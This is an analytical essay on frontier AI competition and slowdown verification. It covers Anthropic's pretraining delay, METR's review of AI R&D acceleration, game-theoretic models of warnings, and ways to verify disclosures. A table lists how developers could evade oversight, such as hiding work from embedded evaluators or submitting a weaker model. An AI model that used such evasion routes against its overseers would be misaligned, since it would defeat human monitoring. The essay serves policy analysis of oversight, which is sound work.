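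A quiet month could also happen by chance. Suppose five companies each release an important model every ten weeks on average, at random times. Together they would average one release every two weeks, but about 14% of the gaps between releases would last longer than four weeks, or three or four gaps a year without anyone slowing down. Real release dates are less random, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

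The lull ended within days. OpenAI restarted its big run on 28 August, and soon had its new model working on the Millennium Prize problems because of a rumour about a rival. On 1 September Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, and OpenAI said that Astra would follow soon. Both companies must have been preparing these releases during August, even though they were quiet in public. Fable 5.1 came 12 weeks after Fable 5, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have rushed it out to exploit OpenAI's troubles.

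### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. No accident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from pushing the frontier to projects such as alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

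Amodei announced all this on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, six weeks is almost half its lead. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though Lifland thinks the actual effect is slightly larger.

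Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. Amodei is counting the time until Anthropic starts training its next generation of models. Customers may have to wait six weeks longer for the new model, and some may buy a competitor's in the meantime. Lifland is counting the time until AI becomes dangerous, which depends on research as a whole. Anthropic's research continues, and its researchers can test ideas and improve existing models on chips that pretraining would otherwise have used.

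The model that Anthropic starts training in January can also benefit from anything its researchers learn in the meantime. For illustration, suppose that better methods recover 35 of the 42 lost days and extra experiments on the spare chips recover another four or five. Dangerous capabilities then arrive two or three days late, even though pretraining starts six weeks late.

The two claims would conflict if Amodei meant that Anthropic had given up six weeks of its lead in capability. By Lifland's figures, it gave up only a few days of that lead. Anthropic may still lose enough sales from the delay to persuade rivals that it is sincere, but the delay gives the world very little extra time.

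However, it could make Anthropic's own models safer. If 100 employees spend just those six weeks on safety, they will do more than 11 person-years of work. Better security could also stop a thief from taking a dangerous model, whenever that model is built.

The 14-day wait would do more to slow progress if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Amodei wants the law to require a longer one, of perhaps 60–90 days at first. The AI Futures Project modelled both:

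| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The longer wait would have to start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. A wait probably has more effect than a single delayed run because the lost time adds up with each new model.

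Rivals can't easily verify either of Anthropic's measures. One reader of StanislavKrym's post about the delay asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic might be able to check whether it had planned to start in November. The 14-day wait is harder to check, because someone would have to know what every researcher was using the new model for.

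### Rivals' reactions so far

Later on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. They proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence can get, but Lotz reports no new delay at OpenAI. They had probably started the essay before Amodei's came out, but may have chosen the day because of it.

On 5 December it was too early to judge how rivals would respond, because only five days had passed. A rival that wanted to exploit the delay would have to find the chips and staff, train a model and prepare it for release. Outsiders might not see the result until well into 2027, and they might never notice if a rival slowed down without announcing it.

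Anthropic may have been responding to its rivals. Another of StanislavKrym's readers pointed out that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. The reader also suspected that Anthropic worried less about Chinese developers now that distillation was becoming harder. A leader that feels safer has more room to slow down, but the reason Amodei gave was a higher standard of safety.

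### Reaction or coincidence

A developer plans a major release months ahead, so it can't train a new frontier model in response to something a rival announced last week. Any quick reaction will therefore show up in decisions it can make sooner, such as moving a release date, changing who gets access, reassigning staff or publishing an essay. Changes to training plans may stay hidden for months.

A company's decision often comes soon after a rival's news just by chance. Suppose a company has four rivals, and each makes an important announcement every four weeks on average, at random times. If the company slows down, there is a 22% chance that any particular rival will announce something in the following week and a 63% chance that at least one of the four will, so an observer looking for a response will usually find an announcement that could be one.

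The ChatGPT episode is better evidence of a reaction than the GPT-5.4-Cyber case, because in 2022 journalists had sources who described what OpenAI's leaders had heard and what they decided because of it. For GPT-5.4-Cyber there is little evidence beyond the timing, and OpenAI's access programme was already running. Plans drawn up before and after a rival's announcement would be better evidence still, but companies rarely publish them.

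### A race in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can see every move and what each player knew at the time. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, pairs of players repeatedly chose between two options, Safe and the faster but riskier Unsafe. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people recruited online.

Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, or 50 each if they tied. Each round also paid a few points:

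- **Both Safe:** 1 point each.
- **Both Unsafe:** 2 points each.
- **One of each:** 2.4 points for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

These rules strongly reward a single Unsafe move. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, the average length of a race, each gets 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins and earns 110.4 points unless there is a setback. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of a setback is only 10%, so the player's expected earnings are about 99 points. This helps explain why players often chose Unsafe in all three versions.

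Before collecting their data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that people with more appetite for risk, as measured by a choice between gambles, would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% version later.

They then looked for other patterns and found that the opponent's previous move best predicted what a player did next. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80–90% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. Players also took more risks when they were behind, although the evidence for this is weaker. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round tended to choose it again later.

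Players were also more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it. This gives some support to the idea of slowing first and in public. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns don't prove cause and effect, because each move depends on everything both players have done before.

Players always saw each other's positions, so the experiment doesn't test how people respond to hidden progress, such as the rumoured chatbot that reportedly worried OpenAI's leaders in 2022.

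## Making disclosure credible without helping rivals

In 2022 OpenAI's leaders reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing a rumour about a rival's chatbot. A developer that publishes evidence of its progress, or warns the public about a dangerous model as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives rivals more reliable information than a rumour. People who want developers to disclose first and then slow down together need ways to prove restraint that don't also push rivals to speed up.

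### A true warning that hints at progress

Ding models a developer with proof that its AI can do something dangerous. If the developer warns the public, others can protect themselves, for instance by patching software. The warning contains no technical details or benchmark scores, but a rival may still suspect that the developer has pulled ahead, because more advanced developers come across such dangers more often. The rival may then start its next training run sooner.

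Suppose that 60% of developers with a dangerous finding are advanced, and that a rival gains from speeding up if it thinks the developer is more than 50% likely to be advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced developer's payoff falls by 3, because it has a lead to lose, and any other developer's falls by 1. Issuing a warning adds 2 to the developer's payoff, minus the effort of checking and editing the evidence, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.

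If the rival never reacted, both kinds of developer would warn equally often. Advanced developers would then issue 60% of the warnings, and the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always reacted, advanced developers wouldn't warn, because they would give up 3 to gain 2. Every warning would then come from a developer that wasn't advanced, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. In the one stable outcome between these extremes, the rival speeds up after 29% of warnings, which makes advanced developers hold back enough findings that only half of all warnings come from them. The rival then gains nothing by reacting more or less often.

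| Benefit of warning | Advanced developers that warn | Other developers that warn | Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | Chance of pursuit after a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7 of 60 | 7 of 40 | 50% | 29% |
| 4 | 14 of 60 | 14 of 40 | 50% | 57% |

A government might double the benefit by rewarding developers that warn. If the rival's behaviour stayed the same, more of the advanced developers would warn, and the rival's belief that a developer issuing a warning is advanced would rise to about 56%. The rival would therefore speed up more often, which would deter advanced developers from warning until that belief fell back to 50%. There would then be twice as many warnings, each twice as likely to provoke pursuit, so pursuit would happen four times as often. An official who checked only whether the warnings were true and what kind of developer issued them would miss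 this increase.

Ding then adds a confidential channel to the people who can fix the danger. Suppose a public warning is worth 4 and a confidential one 3.7, because it reaches fewer defenders. An advanced developer that reports confidentially gives up 0.3 but avoids the chance of losing 3. The two options are equally good when the chance of pursuit is 10%, so pursuit after a public warning falls from 57% to 10%. Developers also report about 38 of every 100 findings instead of 27. But if a confidential report were worth only 2, nobody would use the channel and pursuit would stay at 57%.

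If every developer had to publish its findings, the rival would know that 60% of the reports came from advanced developers, and it would speed up every time.

Warnings can reduce risk even if they prompt rivals to pursue. Ding proves that voluntary warnings lower the overall risk of an accident if the developer's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, because the developer has already weighed the danger from pursuit. This guarantee can fail if the developer also gets outside rewards for warning. Real warnings also tend to reveal more than the ones Ding analyzes. Anthropic published benchmark results along with its warning about Mythos Preview, so rivals didn't have to guess how good the model was.

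### When news of progress discourages a rival

Other models of research races reach the opposite conclusion, that disclosure can discourage rivals from continuing. Ding cites two from 2026. Kocourek and Kováč work out when a company can make a rival give up by revealing a breakthrough. Shao and co-authors study milestones that encourage rivals by showing that a technology works, but also discourage them by showing that the company is further ahead. They find that companies disclose these milestones when the discouraging effect is stronger.

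A made-up example shows how the two effects compete. A rival must spend 30 more to compete for a prize of 100. It thinks there is a 60% chance the technology works and, if it does, a 60% chance of winning. Its expected winnings are 36, more than the 30 it must spend, so it stays in. Then the leader announces a breakthrough, which proves the technology works. If the news cuts the rival's chance of winning to 20%, its expected winnings fall to 20 and it drops out. If the news cuts that chance only to 50%, its expected winnings rise to 50 and it has more reason to compete than before.

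Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up, and accepts that warnings would discourage the rival if the lead were insurmountable. Frontier AI usually looks more like Ding's case than a patent race. A patent can shut out whoever comes second, but several AI companies can sell similar models at once. Rivals copied OpenAI's reasoning models after o1 showed that the approach worked, and OpenAI joined the work on Navier–Stokes when it heard that someone had succeeded.

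A developer about to build rapidly self-improving AI might convince rivals that they could never catch up. A rival company might then give up, but a rival government has other options, such as sabotage. Some proposals cited by Fudenberg and Koh would have the United States and China sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage each other's data centres.

### Ways to disclose

Developers and governments have five main ways to give rivals evidence without publishing everything:

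| Method | What it can prove | What it gives away | How a developer could evade it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | How the company treats its internal models | Secrets to the evaluator, conclusions to everyone else | Keep work out of the evaluators' sight or refuse requests |
| Mandatory reports on internal models | What the developer is willing to state under penalty | That a model exists and roughly what it can do, if published | Define "model" narrowly or write vaguely |
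| Reports of research computing power | An upper limit on the size of training runs | Budgets and the likely date of the next model | Label research as customer service or rent chips through others |
| Confidential sharing through a third party | Whether everyone is within an agreed limit | Sometimes a rival's position | Submit a weaker model |
| Verification between states | What is happening at declared sites | The sites' equipment and weak points | Work at undeclared sites |

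### Embedded evaluators at work

Embedded evaluators are the furthest along of these. Tests of a finished model come too late for many purposes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company long before release, and the amount of harm depends partly on the company's monitoring. An evaluator who works inside the company can examine both the model during development and the monitoring.

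Anthropic began carrying out Amodei's September promise within a week. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the consulting company's AI business, would test models and safeguards from the inside. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a team from METR was getting employee-like access, that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was also working as an evaluator, and that Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

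Anthropic concedes that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a client's fees also has a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn review, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

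Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or refute. Its focus is loss of control, but the same method would work for slowdowns. If an evaluator confirmed that Anthropic had delayed a training run as promised, a rival would learn that Anthropic had kept its word but almost nothing about how the model works.

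### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look so far at a developer's hidden progress. The work took 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on staffing, computing power and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models, but didn't ask to try those models themselves.

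Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main statistical evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

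According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, that interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about the choice of models or the assumed spread of task difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including every developer's models gave 1.4 times. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

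METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other factors mattered more in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, staff estimated that the gain in their own work averaged about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows how well the result applies to messier work.

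Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could describe roughly what was missing, but wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". When a House of Commons committee asked for the full version, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. A second evaluator with the same access could check those conclusions without revealing anything more to rivals.

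### Whether the review reassures rivals or spurs them

METR measured Anthropic's speed but didn't say how far Anthropic was ahead of its rivals. A rival can still work out how a doubled speed would change the gap. If the rival started three months behind and kept to the old pace while Anthropic moved twice as fast, it would be 15 months behind after a year, measured in months of progress at the old pace. That would give it a strong reason to hurry. METR's review also strengthened the evidence that using AI to speed up AI research works.

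The review probably told rivals little that was new, though. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September Amodei had named AI's growing role in building its successors as a main concern. Other developers use their own models in the same way and were probably seeing some acceleration too. The redactions withheld how Anthropic had achieved its speedup, which is the information that would have helped rivals most.

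The review offered rivals little obvious reassurance. A rival deciding whether to hold back wants to know that Anthropic will hold back too, and METR found that Anthropic was speeding up. Scripps News drew the same contrast in its headline, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). At most, rivals could conclude that Anthropic was willing to let outsiders publish an unflattering result. On balance, the review was more likely to spur rivals than to reassure them, though probably only slightly. No public evidence from the month since shows a reaction either way.

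Repeated reviews could be more reassuring because METR could report whether Anthropic had slowed, but METR's measurements would first have to become more precise. If Anthropic slowed from 2 times the old rate to 1.5 times, its new speed would still be well inside the range that METR considered plausible in October.

### What self-reports are worth

Under SB 53, developers send California quarterly risk summaries, which the state can keep confidential. By Ding's reasoning, this is sensible because rivals would learn more from compulsory publication than from voluntary warnings. But confidential reports can't reassure rivals unless an official tells them whether everyone has complied. Quarterly reporting could also leave a breach hidden for three months or more, which may exceed the critical deployment lag beyond which restraint breaks down. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation,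 a small sum for a frontier developer.

METR's reviews give some idea of how far to trust a company's own account. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the danger from automated research was very low. Among other problems, a summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, mostly because of evidence that had appeared after the report.

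The August report had a different weakness. According to Brinsa, Anthropic stated publicly that the speed-up hadn't reached a factor of 2, but the private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither report was clearly false, but a rival that had only the public version would still have got a slightly misleading idea of Anthropic's speed.

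### Counting computing power

Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, so reports of research computing power are easier to check than judgements about capability. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report very large training runs until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These notifications cover the computing power used to train each model, so they don't show how much a developer uses for research as a whole.

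METR found that training computing power didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, so a rival that watched only that figure would have missed it. Anthropic also cites computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information that it shows to evaluators but won't publish. An inspector could limit what rivals learn by confirming only that a developer had stayed under an agreed cap.

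### A go-between

A third party could collect confidential figures from every developer and announce only whether all of them were within an agreed limit. If there are two developers and the answer is no, a developer that kept to the limit learns that its rival exceeded it. If there are five, it learns only that at least one of the other four did. Having more developers therefore protects secrets better but makes it harder to hold any of them to a promise, unless the third party can name the offender once it has confirmed a breach.

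The go-between can't rely on the developers' word alone, because a developer could submit an older model for testing and withhold a stronger one. Adding embedded evaluators to the scheme would help, since they could check the list of models against the models employees use.

Parts of such a system exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, passes some information about threats and vulnerabilities between its members. But no third party regularly compares all frontier developers' internal models and reports whether the developers are keeping to a common limit.

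### Verification between the United States and China

States have shared sensitive technology with rivals when it made both safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States was able to give the Soviet Union the basic designs in the early 1960s because the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each superpower's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and a treaty limiting the size of tests came into force two years later.

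Bucknall and colleagues warn that working together on AI safety could advance dangerous capabilities, help one side more than the other, expose secrets or let somebody hide a backdoor in shared equipment. They think research on verification methods and common protocols is among the safer kinds of cooperation. Inspection rules can reduce the remaining risk. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, the observed country could inspect the aircraft and its sensors beforehand or supply its own. A country could similarly examine any device that foreign inspectors wanted to attach to its chips.

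The United States and China have done little to make their disclosures about AI credible. In November 2024 they agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections to verify this. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it can't prove that either side has slowed down, because each chooses what to report. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed what its best hidden model could do.

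Even proper inspections would miss work at undeclared sites. This is a bigger problem for research that needs fewer chips than for large data centres, which are hard to hide.

### What companies may tell each other

American companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by competitors to delay better products could look like a cartel limiting output. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its argument that competition would lead to unsafe work.

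Exchanging information is less risky legally than agreeing on a pace, but courts can still treat it as illegal if it weakens competition. Plans for future products are especially sensitive. Until 2023, guidance for American health care providers described a fairly safe way to exchange figures on prices and wages. A third party collected the figures from at least five providers, waited until they were more than three months old, and published only combined results. Frontier developers could imitate that, but old, combined figures wouldn't show whether a particular rival is keeping its promise.

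A developer runs much less legal risk if it reports its progress to a government or publishes it without consulting other developers. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them. Congress could grant an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, is no substitute for an antitrust exemption. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies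 police themselves. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval didn't protect oil companies that had fixed prices, so a president's encouragement probably wouldn't protect AI companies that agreed to limit their pace of development.
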